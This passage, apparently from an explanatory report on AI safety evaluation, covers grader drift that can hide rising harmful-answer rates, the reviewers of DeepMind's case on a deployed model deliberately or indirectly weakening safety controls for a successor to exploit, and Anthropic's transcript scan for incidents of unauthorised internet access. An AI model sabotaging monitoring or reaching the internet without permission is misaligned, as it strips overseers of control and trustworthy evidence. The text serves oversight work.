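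A grader from the same lineage can also drift through ordinary error, along with the models it grades. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader misses 10% of them, so it records a rate of 1.8%. If 3% of a later model's answers are harmful and a later grader misses 40% of them, the recorded rate is still 1.8%, even though harmful answers have become 50% more common. Developers should therefore freeze the grader along with the test, check samples of its work against human judgements, and regrade the reference model's answers whenever they replace the grader. A grader from another company's lineage would be less likely to miss the same kinds of harmful answers.

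Reliance on AI can also weaken the people and systems around a model. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe how a deployed model could damage safety controls, either deliberately or because staff came to depend on it too much, in ways its successor could exploit. A re-baselining should therefore examine the developer's monitoring and test systems as well as the model.

Human assessors could not read all the evidence. To look for signs of unauthorised internet access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar severity. An earlier AI-assisted search had missed the fourth incident because it did not cover one set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission while preparing material for METR.
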